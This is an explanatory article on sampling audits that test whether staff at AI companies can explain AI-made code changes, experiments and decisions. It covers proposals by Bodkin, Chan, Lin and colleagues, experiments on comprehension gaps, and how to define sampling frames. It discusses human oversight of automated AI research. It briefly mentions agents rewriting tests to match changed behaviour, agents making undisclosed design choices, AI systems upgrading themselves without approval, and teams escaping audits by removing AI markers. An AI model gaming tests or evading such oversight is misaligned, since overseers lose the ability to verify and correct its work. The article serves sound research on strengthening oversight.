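# Sampling audits of whether engineers can explain AI-made changes

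## What a sampling audit of understanding is and why it was proposed

A sampling audit of understanding checks whether people can explain the work that AI systems do for them. An organisation lists recent changes to its software, experiments and designs, and selects some at random. For each one, an assessor from outside the team questions the staff who directed the work or accepted its result, and scores their answers. The staff may not ask an AI system for the answers. The share of changes they cannot adequately explain is the failure rate, which estimates how much of its own work the organisation no longer understands. The procedure is new, and its advocates propose it mainly for leading AI companies, where AI systems now write most of the code.

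Suppose a sampling audit randomly selects a program that trains a model under many different settings, scores each run, and automatically passes the best version to other teams. Coding agents, AI systems that write and run code over many steps with little supervision, wrote about 70% of it. The team's lead describes the program well from end to end, so the assessor asks what happens to a run that breaks off early. The lead says the program leaves it out of the ranking. A colleague checks the code and finds that the program fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so a run that crashed can outrank runs that finished. Nobody present knows whether this has already happened. The assessor fails the change, although colleagues had reviewed every part of it and it had passed the automatic tests. The example adapts a fictional case that illustrates the audit method in *Comprehension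 Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). In the original case, the auditors chose the program because of warning signs rather than at random.

### Code review, and what an approval shows

The team in the example had followed normal practice. Software engineers keep the authoritative copy of a program in a shared store called a repository, and in most large teams nobody edits it directly. An engineer edits a separate copy and then opens a pull request, a page that shows colleagues which lines the edit would add and remove and lets them comment. Colleagues read the edits in a step called code review. Once a reviewer approves, somebody merges the pull request, which adds the edits to the shared copy that everyone else builds on. Automatic tests usually run before the merge and flag edits that break known behaviour.

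Code review catches mistakes and spreads knowledge. In *Comprehension Debt*, an essay on AI-written code, Osmani (2026) stresses that reading a colleague's pull request forces the reader to understand it, exposes hidden assumptions, and leaves more than one person knowing what the code does. However, Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Bacchelli and Bird in which reviewers named understanding the change as their main difficulty.

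An approval, however, looks the same in the repository whether the reviewer traced the logic line by line or only noticed that the code was tidy and the tests passed. This mattered less when people wrote the code, because at least the author had worked out the logic. When an agent writes the change, the engineer who requested it may know only what they asked for. If the reviewer then skims it, the change can enter the shared copy without any person understanding how it works.

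Engineers are likely to skim AI-made changes because there is so much code to review. Osmani observes that a junior engineer can now generate code faster than a senior engineer can critically check it, which reverses the old balance between writing and reviewing. Tests are a limited safeguard because engineers write them only for behaviour they have thought of, and an agent that alters a program's behaviour may also rewrite hundreds of tests to match. Somebody then has to judge whether the rewritten tests are right. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues more generally that supervising agents means reviewing a massive amount of material with substantial mental effort, and that having a human in the loop helps only if that human can independently see what is happening in it.

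Surveys suggest that many engineers approve work they only partly follow. In 2026 LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and team leads in the United States and Europe. According to Inc. Russia, 82% said that staff still check most or all AI-written code by hand, but 58% said that they grasp only its general intent, and a further 11% mainly check that it runs and passes its tests. TechRadar's *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* reports a survey by the vendor TestMu AI, in which 81% of teams had merged AI-written code that they did not fully understand. That figure deserves some caution because TestMu AI argues for more independent verification of AI output, and because plenty of human-written code would also count as not fully understood. The most telling result in the LeadDev survey compares the two kinds of code. Only 26% were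 confident that they understand AI-written code as well as code that a person wrote. These are all people's opinions of their own understanding, which nobody tested.

### How much of the work AI now does

The leading AI developers publish their own figures on how much of their code AI writes, and no outsider has a comparable view. Bodkin and colleagues collect several of these figures. Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged as of May 2026. Google's chief executive said at the company's 2026 Cloud Next conference that AI generated 75% of its new code, with engineers approving it. A few months earlier, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) had cited a figure of 50% from Google's parent company. The companies may count differently, and the figures don't measure the share of decisions made by AI.

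A third figure is more relevant to who understands the work. Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its research and development in August 2026. On the scale Anthropic used, an AI system leads a task when it does most of the work from a high-level request while a human supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do all three without understanding the result.

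### From a definition of oversight to an audit

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues defined oversight of AI research as the extent to which an actor understands the research process and exercises informed control over it, for instance by reviewing AI output for errors. Under this definition, an organisation can keep up its reviews while losing the understanding that oversight also requires. They call the difference between the oversight that the work needs and the oversight it gets the "oversight gap". Automation could narrow this gap, since agents leave extensive logs and AI tools can help with checking. It could also widen it, by producing more work to review and by reducing the hands-on contact through which researchers learn their own systems. Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics to find out which is happening, but none directly tests what staff understand. The metric closest to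 a sampling audit would count the defects in randomly selected pull requests.

A proposal to test people had appeared some weeks earlier in *Position* (Lin, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a paper dated 31 January. It defines a Cognitive Integrity Threshold, the least a person must understand for their oversight to mean anything. The threshold consists of three abilities: to check an output beyond whether it looks plausible, to reconstruct the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and to recognise when the work has crossed a boundary and someone should halt it or call for help. Strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. For software, engineers must know the assumptions a program rests on, the conditions that must always hold while it runs, the ways it can fail, and why its designers chose one structure over another. They do not have to remember the syntax of a programming language.

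In the checks Lin and colleagues propose, an engineer works without AI, and might walk through a program's logic or diagnose a bug that the examiner has planted. An explanation given with an assistant's help shows what the engineer and the assistant can do together, but the organisation needs to know what the engineer can do when the assistant is absent, wrong or in dispute. Lin and colleagues want the checks to be periodic and light, with corrective action where they reveal full dependence on AI. They also claim that oversight tends to collapse abruptly, because AI makes up for missing knowledge in routine work and the loss shows only when something unusual happens. If so, an organisation could not wait for incidents to find out how much its engineers understand. But the claim rests on argument and older research into automation. Lin and colleagues do not specify a measured level of understanding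 at which oversight would collapse, who should run the checks, or which work the checks should cover.

People may not need this kind of understanding at all. Chan and colleagues themselves mention the precedent of higher-level programming languages. Programmers once wrote in assembly, a notation close to the processor's own instructions. Nearly all of them now use higher-level languages instead, and they build far more complex programs that behave roughly as intended. If an agent is just a better compiler (the tool that translates a programming language into machine instructions), quizzing engineers on agent-written code makes as little sense as quizzing them on assembly.

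But the comparison fails on an important point, because a compiler translates exact text by fixed rules and rarely makes errors, while a request to an agent leaves many decisions open. Osmani notes that two engineers working from the same specification will produce systems that differ in many observable ways, because no specification covers every odd case and trade-off. The rule about crashed runs in the opening example was such a decision. An agent probably made it, and the team didn't know about it. Auditors have reason to ask about decisions like this and little reason to ask about syntax. Better agents would make bad decisions rarer, which weakens the case for audits, but Lin and colleagues answer that rare failures also give people less practice in spotting and repairing them.

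Bodkin and colleagues built on both papers in October 2026 and moved from checks to an audit. They start from a 2024 statement by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of scientists, that an AI system should not be able to replicate or upgrade itself without explicit human approval and help. They argue that approval is meaningless if the person giving it does not understand what they are approving. A company that intends to honour the statement while AI does most of its research therefore has to show that its people understand that research, and existing forms of assurance do not check this. Tests of dangerous capabilities examine the model, and ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, covers management processes. Even in the most far-reaching scheme they found for auditing AI companies, auditors interview staff only about how procedures work in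 practice.

Bodkin and colleagues think human oversight will fail because AI systems produce more ordinary work than people read, well before the work becomes too advanced for experts to follow, which had long been researchers' worry. They quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote in 2026 that he barely looks at raw code anymore. A few remarks by employees prove little about a whole company. They also cite a study of public code repositories in which human reviewers' comments per line of code fell by about half from early 2024, though this is only an indirect sign of attention. If they are right about volume, an audit becomes more useful, because a failure usually means that nobody took the time to understand the change, and a company can fix that. The stakes are higher in AI research than in most software because a flaw in the code that trains a model can pass into the model,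 where it may go undetected and where fixing it means retraining.

The proposed comprehension audit resembles a thesis defence. Auditors study a piece of work, call in those responsible at short notice, question them for perhaps ninety minutes, and grade the answers. Other industries already examine people in this way, and regulators license nuclear power plant operators partly by examination. Engineers understand the principles of a nuclear plant well, but nobody can yet fully explain why a large neural network behaves as it does. Auditors therefore grade staff only on what they could know: the design, the code, the process they followed and the results they obtained.

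### Indicator and gate

An organisation can use such an audit as an indicator or as a gate, and the two uses need different designs. As an indicator, the audit measures how often staff fail to explain a change. If they fail to explain 10 of the 40 changes drawn this quarter, the failure rate in the sample is 25%, which managers or a regulator can compare with the previous quarter's rate. The comparison is meaningful only if the changes were picked at random, and no single result matters much. As a gate, the audit stops a team that cannot explain a change from releasing anything that depends on that change until the team can explain it. Here auditors do better to pick changes where they suspect trouble, and each verdict has to be right, because a wrong one either delays sound work or allows the release of work that nobody understands.

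Bodkin and colleagues want both, but emphasise the gate. They complain that with metrics such as those of Chan and colleagues, nobody knows what value should cause alarm or what to do when it appears. The complaint is fair, and it also applies to a failure rate, since there is no agreed level at which a company understands too little of its own work. A gate avoids the problem by committing the company in advance to a standard for each change. However, a programme that audits 20 changes out of 2,000 can directly hold back at most 20. For the other 1,980, it depends on deterrence and on tougher measures after repeated failures. Bodkin and colleagues expect deterrence, and cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully.

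Running both uses in one programme has drawbacks. Cases that auditors pick on suspicion will probably fail more often than average and would inflate the failure rate, so Bodkin and colleagues ask for separate reporting of sampled and hand-picked audits. The threat of a blocked release also gives a team a motive to cram beforehand and contest the verdict afterwards. They try to limit this with short notice and a ban on reprisals against individuals. An audit without consequences would likely get franker answers, but it would give a busy team less reason to keep up its understanding.

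Bodkin and colleagues list the lack of real-world experience among the limits of their proposal. They suggest a pilot of about three months at a leading developer, with results used only as an indicator and not to restrict work. The pilot would need outside evaluators to have access similar to an employee's. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised such access, but neither promise covers testing what staff understand. As of 7 October 2026, no developer appears to have announced a sampling audit of understanding, though the proposal was published only that month and a company could run an audit internally without saying so.

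## What experiments show about people's understanding of AI-made code

Without audit results, the nearest evidence comes from experiments on programmers. In a typical experiment, people write a small program with or without an AI tool, and researchers then test how well they understand it. The results can help an audit designer decide how large a gap in understanding to expect between AI-made and hand-written code, and which questions would reveal it.

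### How large the gap is

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested 35 students, academic staff and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short Java program by hand, produced a second by prompting a chat assistant built on a large language model (LLM), and only read the task description for a third. The tasks were small, such as turning a percentage into a grade. The researchers told participants the study was about code quality and efficiency, which gave them no particular reason to study the code. Once a participant's programs passed a set of tests, the experimenter planted four errors in each, for instance by reversing a condition, and five in a ready-made solution to the third task. Participants then had to find the errors without help.

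Participants found 88.5% of the errors in code they had written, 80% in code they had generated and 66.9% in code they had never seen. They missed 16 of 140 errors in their own code and 28 of 140 in the generated code. They also needed about 22% less time per error in their own code than in generated code, after an adjustment for differences between people and tasks. The size of that effect is very uncertain because there were so few participants. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about 1% to 38%. The difference between generated and unseen code was much clearer, since participants needed less than half as much time per error in code they had generated. They had evidently learned something from prompting an assistant and fitting its output into a program.

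A larger experiment used questions instead of planted errors. For *More Code, Less Understanding?*, Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues recruited 47 students, 8 researchers and 14 professional developers. Each participant did one task with any AI tools they liked and another without AI, with up to 75 minutes per task. One task was to add features to a simple Snake game. An AI model then wrote questions about each person's code, 1,170 in all, and the researchers discarded the 120 that were trivial or made no sense. Participants had 20 minutes to write their answers and could look at their code, but could not use AI or search the web. The researchers marked each answer right or wrong without knowing whether the participant had used AI for that task.

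AI use multiplied the odds of a correct answer (the number of right answers for every wrong one) by 0.58, with a confidence interval from 0.38 to 0.91. Because most answers were right, the share of correct answers fell by less than the odds did. Somebody who would answer 90% of the questions correctly without AI would answer about 84% correctly with it. Martin-Lopez and colleagues put the average drop at 6 percentage points, with an interval from 1 to 11. But people completed much more of the task with AI, with a median completion score of 84 out of 100, compared with 35 without it.

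The gap in understanding between people who worked with AI and those who worked without it varied widely by task. Undergraduates answered 82% of questions correctly with AI and 85% without. On one task, master's students who wrote a suite of tests from scratch averaged 55% with AI and 93% without. Only twelve students did this task across both groups, so the exact figures mean little. But it was also the task on which AI helped most, raising the median completion score from 42.5 to 100. If people understand least where AI does most of the work, the gap should be wider at a company that hands whole projects to agents.

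*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) reports a result in the same direction for coding agents. In the experiment, 54 computer science students built a browser-based variant of noughts and crosses. Half worked with an agent that edited their files directly. The other half had a chatbot that offered only short, generic examples, so they had to write the code themselves. On twelve multiple-choice questions about their own code, agent users averaged roughly 67% and chatbot users 84%. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for prior skill and for how much of the game each student had finished. Both groups had some AI help, so the experiment compares delegating code with writing it. The gap between using an agent and using no AI could be different.

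Two smaller experiments found no clear loss, and both had people modify existing software. Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) asked 15 graduate students to add features to a sports web application of 3,818 lines, first without GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and then with it. With Copilot they worked about twice as fast on the first part of the task and passed more tests. On questions about the application, they scored 52% without Copilot and 48% with it, a difference that chance easily explains. But everyone used Copilot second, when they already knew the application better, which could have hidden a loss. The experiment was also small, and scores varied between people by about 3 points out of 15, so a real drop of one or two points could have gone unnoticed.

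The other experiment, by Alakmeh and colleagues (2026), had 21 participants modify an unfamiliar application. According to Oertel and colleagues, it found no major difference in comprehension between working with and without AI. It did identify a group of developers who let the AI direct their work. These developers performed well only while they had the AI, and struggled with questions about the code and with tasks that required applying what they had learned.

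These results conflict with the others less than they seem to. Qiao and colleagues asked mainly about the surrounding application, which neither the students nor Copilot had written, and half an hour of work by hand is not enough to learn it. Even without AI, the students answered only about half the questions correctly. In an audit, engineers who change a large system by hand will also fail some questions about it. Assessors can tell how much of a failure rate is due to AI only if they ask those engineers comparable questions.

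In another frequently cited experiment, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 developers worked with a Python library, a package of ready-made code, that was new to them. Oertel and colleagues report that those who had AI assistance scored lower on a later quiz, especially if they had delegated the writing of code. According to Qiao and colleagues, the largest difference was on questions about debugging. The quiz tested what people had learned about the library, and someone can understand a particular program without learning much that they can use elsewhere. For an audit, the result is therefore weaker evidence about whether staff understand the change in front of them than about whether they are building the knowledge to judge the next one.

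### Which questions reveal it

An assessor can ask for a prediction of what a change will do in a stated case, or for an explanation of how it works and why somebody made it that way. Prediction questions seem the more promising, because a general description of the program is not enough to answer them. So far the experiments give them little support. Balepur and colleagues asked four types of question, with these average scores:

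| What the student had to do | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise which of two equivalent snippets was in their code | 59% | 96% |
| Say what a piece of their code was for | 63% | 86% |
| Select the names that occurred in their code | 70% | 79% |
| Predict what would happen if the code were different | 74% | 75% |

The widest gap is on recognising snippets, where agent users did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. But the two snippets did the same thing, so the question tested memory for wording, which an engineer doesn't need. The second row matters more. Agent users were 23 points behind on saying what a function is for, and a student who cannot do that will have trouble finding a fault in it.

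The groups did about equally well on the prediction questions. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent still understand how the website behaves even if they do not know the code. The first explanation is plausible because one question showed students a line that names part of the page and asked what would happen if the name changed while the rest of the website stayed the same. Anyone with basic knowledge of web pages can work that out without having seen the program. Each student also answered at most three such questions. The result therefore counts against using easy predictions about isolated lines to test understanding, but it leaves open how well people would predict a case that depends on a hard-to-spot decision in the change, such as how a program ranks runs that crashed.

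In the Copilot experiment, students answered questions about what would happen if somebody removed a block of code. They got 57% of the marks for these without Copilot and 50% with it, a difference again well within the range of chance. Students whose test results improved most with Copilot tended to lose the most marks on these questions. But Qiao and colleagues looked for such a pattern in five categories of question, and this one was no longer statistically significant once they corrected for making five comparisons.

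The evidence for explanation questions is also weaker than it first appears. Martin-Lopez and colleagues asked closed questions, which people answered by pointing to a line of code, and open questions about the program's logic and the reasons for their choices. AI use reduced the odds of a correct answer to an open question by a statistically significant amount (odds ratio 0.45, interval 0.23 to 0.88), while the effect on closed questions fell just short of significance (0.61, interval 0.34 to 1.08). *How does AI-assisted coding impact code comprehension?*, an article in the engineering managers' newsletter Research-Driven Engineering Leadership, concluded from this that the loss was concentrated in the questions that matter most, but the two intervals largely overlap.

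That conclusion goes too far, because the two intervals overlap almost entirely. Treating the two results as independent gives a rough ratio of 0.74 between them, with an interval from about 0.3 to 1.8, so the effect on open questions could be much larger than on closed ones or somewhat smaller. The open questions also mixed explanations of why a participant had chosen an approach with predictions about hypothetical cases, such as which faults would go undetected if somebody removed a certain test. The experiment therefore cannot show whether explanations or predictions work better. This difference in significance is not a good reason to ask open questions in an audit, though there are other reasons to do so.

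Tests with planted errors did show a difference between generated and self-written code, even in programs of a few lines. These tests partly measured memory, since participants said they had spotted 59% of the errors they found in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% in generated code. An engineer who has forgotten a program after some months could therefore score badly on this test and still be able to work out again how it functions.

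Practical tasks, such as extending a program, have a different weakness as a test of understanding, because the result also depends on the quality of the agent's code. Balepur and colleagues also asked students to add features to their game without the agent, and the two groups did about equally well. Their analysis suggests that agent users were helped by starting from better code but held back by understanding it less, and that the two effects cancelled out.

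### How people used the tools

People who used the same tool differed greatly in how much they understood. In the agent experiment, seven students accepted the agent's edits one file at a time and averaged 78% on the questions. Six others sent their next request, which accepted the edits automatically, and averaged 62%. Both groups averaged lower than the students who had written their own code.

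Among students using Copilot, those who understood more went back to look at the code after writing or inserting it about 11 times on average, compared with about twice for those who understood less. The students who understood less spent 24% of their time reading Copilot's responses, three times the share of the other group. Oertel and colleagues found that people took longer to find errors if they had copied more of the task description into their prompts and kept more of the assistant's code. PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity* reports that in the library experiment, the four people who handed everything to the AI finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39% on the quiz.

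These groups are very small and were not randomly assigned. Skilled programmers may both check more and understand more, in which case telling everyone to check would help less than one would expect from the figures. In the agent experiment, the students who reviewed each file had scored higher on a test of web programming beforehand. The differences still matter for an audit. Two teams using the same agent could have very different failure rates, so an organisation cannot judge how well its staff understand their code from how much they use AI.

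Passing tests is no substitute for understanding either. All the code in the planted-error experiment had passed the researchers' tests before anyone looked for errors. Participants did not test generated code noticeably more than their own, although producing it had taken them about ten minutes less. Ten of them said they had checked it only superficially, and one described the approach as "tests pass, zap, done".

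### Whether people know what they do not understand

An organisation could send out a questionnaire instead of paying for an audit if people could judge their own understanding accurately. Their judgements do carry some information. In the agent experiment, students who rated their understanding of their code higher also scored higher on the questions, and the self-ratings accounted for about a third of the variation in scores. Some of that may only reflect the difference between the two groups, since chatbot users both rated themselves higher and scored higher. Oertel and colleagues found that each extra point of self-rated understanding on a five-point scale was associated with about 20% less time per planted error, although the interval again runs from almost no reduction to about 35%.

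However, the ratings were too coarse to show much about a particular piece of code. Of the 33 participants who gave them, 27 rated their understanding of the generated code at 4 or 5 out of 5, and 18 gave it the same rating as their own code. The group then missed a fifth of the errors in the generated code. In interviews afterwards, all of them agreed that they generally understand generated code less well than their own. By then the researchers had revealed the purpose of the study, which may have encouraged that answer. Even so, people seem to recognise this tendency in general more readily than in the program in front of them.

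Engineers in the LeadDev survey were therefore probably right to report low confidence in AI-written code, but their answers cannot show how many changes they would fail to explain. Self-ratings in the experiments were only modestly accurate, even though participants had nothing to lose by admitting ignorance. Organisations probably can't expect better accuracy, because staff whose release depends on the answer would have a reason to rate themselves generously.

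People can understand code without regarding it as their own, and the reverse. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), an experiment with 55 participants, those who used ChatGPT considered 45% of the code they submitted to be their own, compared with 81% for those who worked without AI. More than a third of the ChatGPT users would have named it as a co-author or the main author. Auditors ask staff to answer for code as if it were their own work, and some staff may not see it that way.

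### What carries over to a leading AI company

Most of the people in these experiments were students, and the samples of professionals are too small to support separate conclusions. Among the professionals and researchers in the 69-person experiment, the effect went in the same direction but was not statistically significant, according to Research-Driven Engineering Leadership. There is also no sign that experience protects people. In the planted-error experiment, each additional year of professional work was associated with about 5% more time per error, after adjusting for self-rated skill, but this odd result comes from a small sample and is too weak to rely on. A much larger experiment by Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers, but it was designed to measure how easily other developers could build on AI-assisted code, not how well the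 original developers understood it.

The tasks were also short, lasting 75 minutes at most. Participants usually worked on programs of a few hundred lines or less and answered questions straight afterwards. Staff at an AI company might have to explain a change to a much larger system several weeks after accepting it. They would also forget some details of hand-written code in that time, so the delay could raise the failure rate without widening the gap between AI-made and hand-written code. The size of the system is more worrying, because three participants in the planted-error experiment saw little or no difference between the two kinds of code but expected one to appear as tasks grew.

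The tools were already dated when the results appeared. Oertel and colleagues used a small model with its reasoning mode switched off, and in their own trials it never produced working code at the first attempt on one of the three tasks. Balepur and colleagues built their agent on GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. An unreliable assistant forces people to read and repair its code, and five participants in the planted-error experiment said their own programming mistakes had shown them where to look for errors later. People get much less of that practice with agents that work for hours and usually get things right, so the gap is more likely to be wider than narrower with current agents. Better agents might also write clearer code, and students in the agent experiment did understand shorter files better, but clear code helps only people who read it.

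One difference works in the opposite direction, because participants generally did not expect a test of their understanding, whereas staff at an audited company would know that an assessor might question them. Oertel and colleagues cite three experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues (2021), each with 172 people, in which those who used an outside aid to avoid memorising things did worse on a surprise memory test. The loss almost disappeared when they knew the test was coming. Those experiments did not involve programming, and remembering is easier than understanding, but they give some support to the hope that the prospect of an audit would itself make people pay more attention.

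The experiments report average scores, while an audit counts the changes that fall below a pass mark. Even a precise figure for the gap between the averages would not be enough to predict an audit's failure rate, which depends heavily on where the pass mark is set. Suppose scores average 85% for hand-written changes and 79% for AI-made ones, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points. With a pass mark of 70%, 16% of hand-written changes and 27% of AI-made ones would fail. With a pass mark of 50%, 1% and 3% would fail.

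## Defining which changes can be drawn and who answers for them

Before drawing any changes, an organisation needs a sampling frame, which lists every change that could be drawn and the people who will answer for each one. The failure rate applies only to the work on that list, and it depends on what counts as one change as well as on the pass mark.

### Three possible units

The pull request is the easiest unit to list because the repository already stores each one's date, author and approver. However, a pull request is often only part of a larger piece of work, and an engineer may be able to explain twenty edits one by one without knowing what they do together.

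The list also misses edits that reach the shared copy without a pull request. Engineers and agents save edits in small batches called commits, which some teams let them add directly. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) compared their own count of agents' commits with another group's count of agents' pull requests. Over the same period, the pull-request count missed 79% of the public repositories where commits revealed the use of Anthropic's agent, Claude Code. The mix of work also differed. For Devin, an agent that uses both routes, new features made up 45% of classified pull requests but only 21% of classified commits, which more often fixed bugs. A company avoids this problem if it requires a pull request for every edit and its agents can't bypass the rule.

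Bodkin and colleagues use a larger unit, the contribution. They define it by its purpose and effect, as research or development that somebody is accountable for and that changes the company's products or beliefs. Adding a new dataset to a model's training is one example. A contribution may consist of hundreds of commits, or the work of hundreds of agents running at once. This unit lets assessors ask how the parts work together, but companies don't usually keep a list of contributions. Bodkin and colleagues have auditors find candidates by following releases, code, experiments and the allocation of computing power. That works when auditors choose cases by judgement, but a random draw needs a complete list. To make one, somebody has to group the quarter's work by a written rule, such as combining everything under the same item in the project plan. The audited team should not do the grouping,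 because it could hide weak spots inside larger projects.

Experiments and decisions are harder still to list. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, divides the work of building a leading model into engineering and research, which includes choosing experiments, interpreting the results and deciding what to try next. Much of this research never appears in a pull request. In a second fictional case from Bodkin and colleagues, an engineer reruns a benchmark after a strange result and leaves the first run out of the report. Such a choice changes no code but can affect whether a company releases a model.

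To draw such decisions at random, a company needs a register in which staff record each important conclusion or decision when they reach it, with the evidence and the name of whoever accepted it. Staff will forget some entries and may leave out those they would rather not defend. Assessors can estimate how much is missing by taking a recent release, listing the decisions it must have depended on, and counting how many are in the register.

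| Unit | Where the list comes from | What the failure rate is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Pull request | The repository | Merged sets of edits |
| Contribution | Records grouped by a written rule | Whole pieces of work |
| Experiment or decision | A register kept by staff | Recorded conclusions and decisions |

A company could reasonably sample from pull requests or contributions for engineering and from a register for research, as long as it reports the two failure rates separately.

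### How the size of the unit alters the rate

Large changes fail the audit more often than small ones, even when staff understand every part equally well. Suppose each aspect of a change, such as how it handles missing data, independently has a 2% chance of a serious gap in understanding, and one gap fails the change. A change with 5 aspects would then fail about 10% of the time (1 − 0.98⁵), and a change with 20 aspects about 33% of the time (1 − 0.98²⁰). A company could therefore cut its failure rate from 33% to 10%, without improving anyone's understanding, by splitting every 20-aspect change into four equal parts.

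Real gaps are probably not independent, because an engineer who skimmed one part of a change is likely to have skimmed the rest. The gaps then fall in fewer changes, and the size of a change has less effect on the failure rate. If engineers either understood every aspect of a change or had a gap in all of them, the rate would be 2% at any size. The rate also depends on how many aspects the assessor has time to examine. An assessor who examines only 5 of the 20 aspects will again fail about 10% of changes. Fixing the number of aspects examined would therefore make the rate steadier, but would leave most of a large change unexamined.

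The unit also determines how much large projects count. Assessors can avoid grouping all the work in advance by drawing a pull request and then questioning the team about the whole contribution it belongs to, but this makes contributions with many pull requests more likely to be picked. Suppose a quarter's work consists of 500 small contributions with one pull request each and 10 large ones with 50 each, and that staff would fail on 10% of the small ones and 40% of the large ones. If assessors draw from a list of contributions, large ones rarely come up and the expected failure rate is about 11%, which is the share of contributions that are poorly understood. If they draw pull requests, half the draws lead to a large contribution and the expected rate is 25%, which is the share of pull requests that belong to a poorly understood contribution.

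### Finding the AI-made changes

An organisation that wants to audit only AI-made changes has to identify them first. In their study of public repositories, Bodkin and colleagues looked for three kinds of trace:

- Commit markers are lines in the message saved with a commit, for instance one that names the agent as co-author.
- Agent accounts are accounts that belong to an AI tool and open pull requests themselves.
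- Branch names are the names of the separate copies in which people and agents edit. Some tools begin them with a standard prefix such as "codex/".

Commit markers are rarely wrong when they are present. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) reports that a manual check of 500 commits naming an agent as author or co-author found every label correct. Branch names are less reliable. Bodkin and colleagues sampled pull requests that they had identified by branch name alone, and found other evidence of an agent's involvement for 98% of those with the prefix "copilot/", 95% for "codex/", 49% for "cursor/" and 42% for "claude/". The rest may also have involved an agent, because an agent's branch that a person went on editing looks the same as a branch that a person named. Including the doubtful cases hardly changed AI's share of pull requests in the second quarter of 2026, which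 was 16.8% with them and 16.7% without.

Missing traces are the bigger problem, which is why Bodkin and colleagues call their figure of 17% a floor. An engineer can accept an AI tool's suggestions while typing, or have it write code on their own computer, and then commit the result under their own name. Some tools, including the command-line version of OpenAI's Codex, leave no marker by default. Many teams also use squash merges, which combine all the commits in a pull request into one and can erase the markers. Relying on a single kind of trace makes the undercount much worse. Khosravani and Mockus found 850,157 Claude Code commits by searching for both account names and markers in messages. Searching by account name alone would have found 3.3% of them.

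Software that tries to recognise AI-made changes without these traces does not solve the problem. In *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) hid the markers in commits from 1,226 public repositories and tested whether detectors could still identify the agents' work. Agents had made 5.9% of the 2.7 million commits in the main test. The most precise detector found about half of the agents' commits, but two-thirds of the commits it flagged were labelled as human. Detectors relied mainly on the length and wording of commit messages. In a typical repository, Claude Code's messages were 73 words long and people's were 10, but anyone can remove this difference by changing a setting.

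At a company where agents make most of the commits, false alarms would matter less and missed commits would matter more. If the same detector performed equally well where agents made 80% of commits, about 97% of the commits it flagged would be agents' work, but so would about two-thirds of those it didn't flag.

A failure rate based on such traces therefore covers only visibly AI-made changes, and a team can escape the audit by turning its markers off. Horikawa and colleagues recommend that tools record AI authorship at commit time, in a form that survives squash merges. A company can require this of its staff more easily than an open-source project can of its contributors. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects, in which 118 had a policy on AI and only about half of those policies required contributors to disclose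 its use.

### Drawing from all changes

A simpler approach is to draw from all changes and determine AI's share only in those drawn. For 40 changes, though not for thousands, assessors can read the agents' logs and ask the staff how they worked. Because any change can be drawn, nobody can avoid the audit by removing an AI label.

Anthropic describes one way to measure the share in its documentation for Claude Code. The system compares the lines a pull request added with what Claude Code wrote in sessions from 21 days before the merge to 2 days after it. It does not credit Claude Code with lines that a person has rewritten by more than 20%, and Anthropic calls its figures an underestimate. The system labels a pull request as AI-assisted if even one line matches, which is too loose for an audit of changes that AI mostly made. It would be more useful to set a threshold for the share of matching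 lines, perhaps half. Assessors can't tell from matching lines who made the design decisions, so they should also ask what the engineer specified and what the agent chose. They should classify each change before scoring it, because a poor performance may otherwise influence the label.

This approach uses some of the sample on hand-written changes. If AI made 80% of changes, a draw of 40 would contain about 32 AI-made ones, but at 17% it would contain only about 7. A company's published share of AI-written code may not match its share of AI-made changes, because AI-made changes tend to be larger. In the public repositories that Bodkin and colleagues studied, pull requests with traces of AI made up 17% of the total but contained 22.5% of the lines. Drawing from all changes still seems the better choice at a leading AI company, because hand-written changes are few there and serve as a comparison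 for the AI-made ones. The main result is then the share of all changes that staff cannot explain, broken down to show the rate for AI-made changes.

### Bulk accounts and unlogged work

Some accounts use automation to submit changes in bulk. Bodkin and colleagues found 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. These accounts' share of merged pull requests rose from 4.7% in early 2024 to 15.2% in the second quarter of 2026, while the proportion that a person had reviewed fell from about half to below 30%. The researchers identified the accounts by volume alone, so some may not use AI.

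At that share, about 6 of 40 drawn changes would come from bulk accounts. The audit should include them, even though leaving them out would be easier, because otherwise the failure rate would cover only the work that gets the most human attention. Assessors should question whoever runs the automation. That person can't be expected to remember every edit but should know the rules by which the automation makes and merges them, and what happens when one goes wrong. If nobody directed or accepted a change, assessors should count it as a failure, because no one could explain it. Routine updates, such as new version numbers for outside software, can form a separate stratum so that they don't crowd out more important work.

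Auditors cannot draw work that nobody logs. Bodkin and colleagues concede that a secret project could escape an audit, but they expect large ones to come to light because leading AI companies track who uses large amounts of computing power. That tracking does not help with small experiments. A quick test on one machine may leave no record and still persuade a team to abandon a safety measure. Audits could make the problem worse if teams learn that nobody questions them about unrecorded work, which is a good reason to repeat the backward check on the register every quarter.

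### One engineer or the whole team

The account that opened a pull request may belong to an agent, so the sampling frame should list who requested each change and who approved it. The assessor can then question one of them alone or let the whole team answer.
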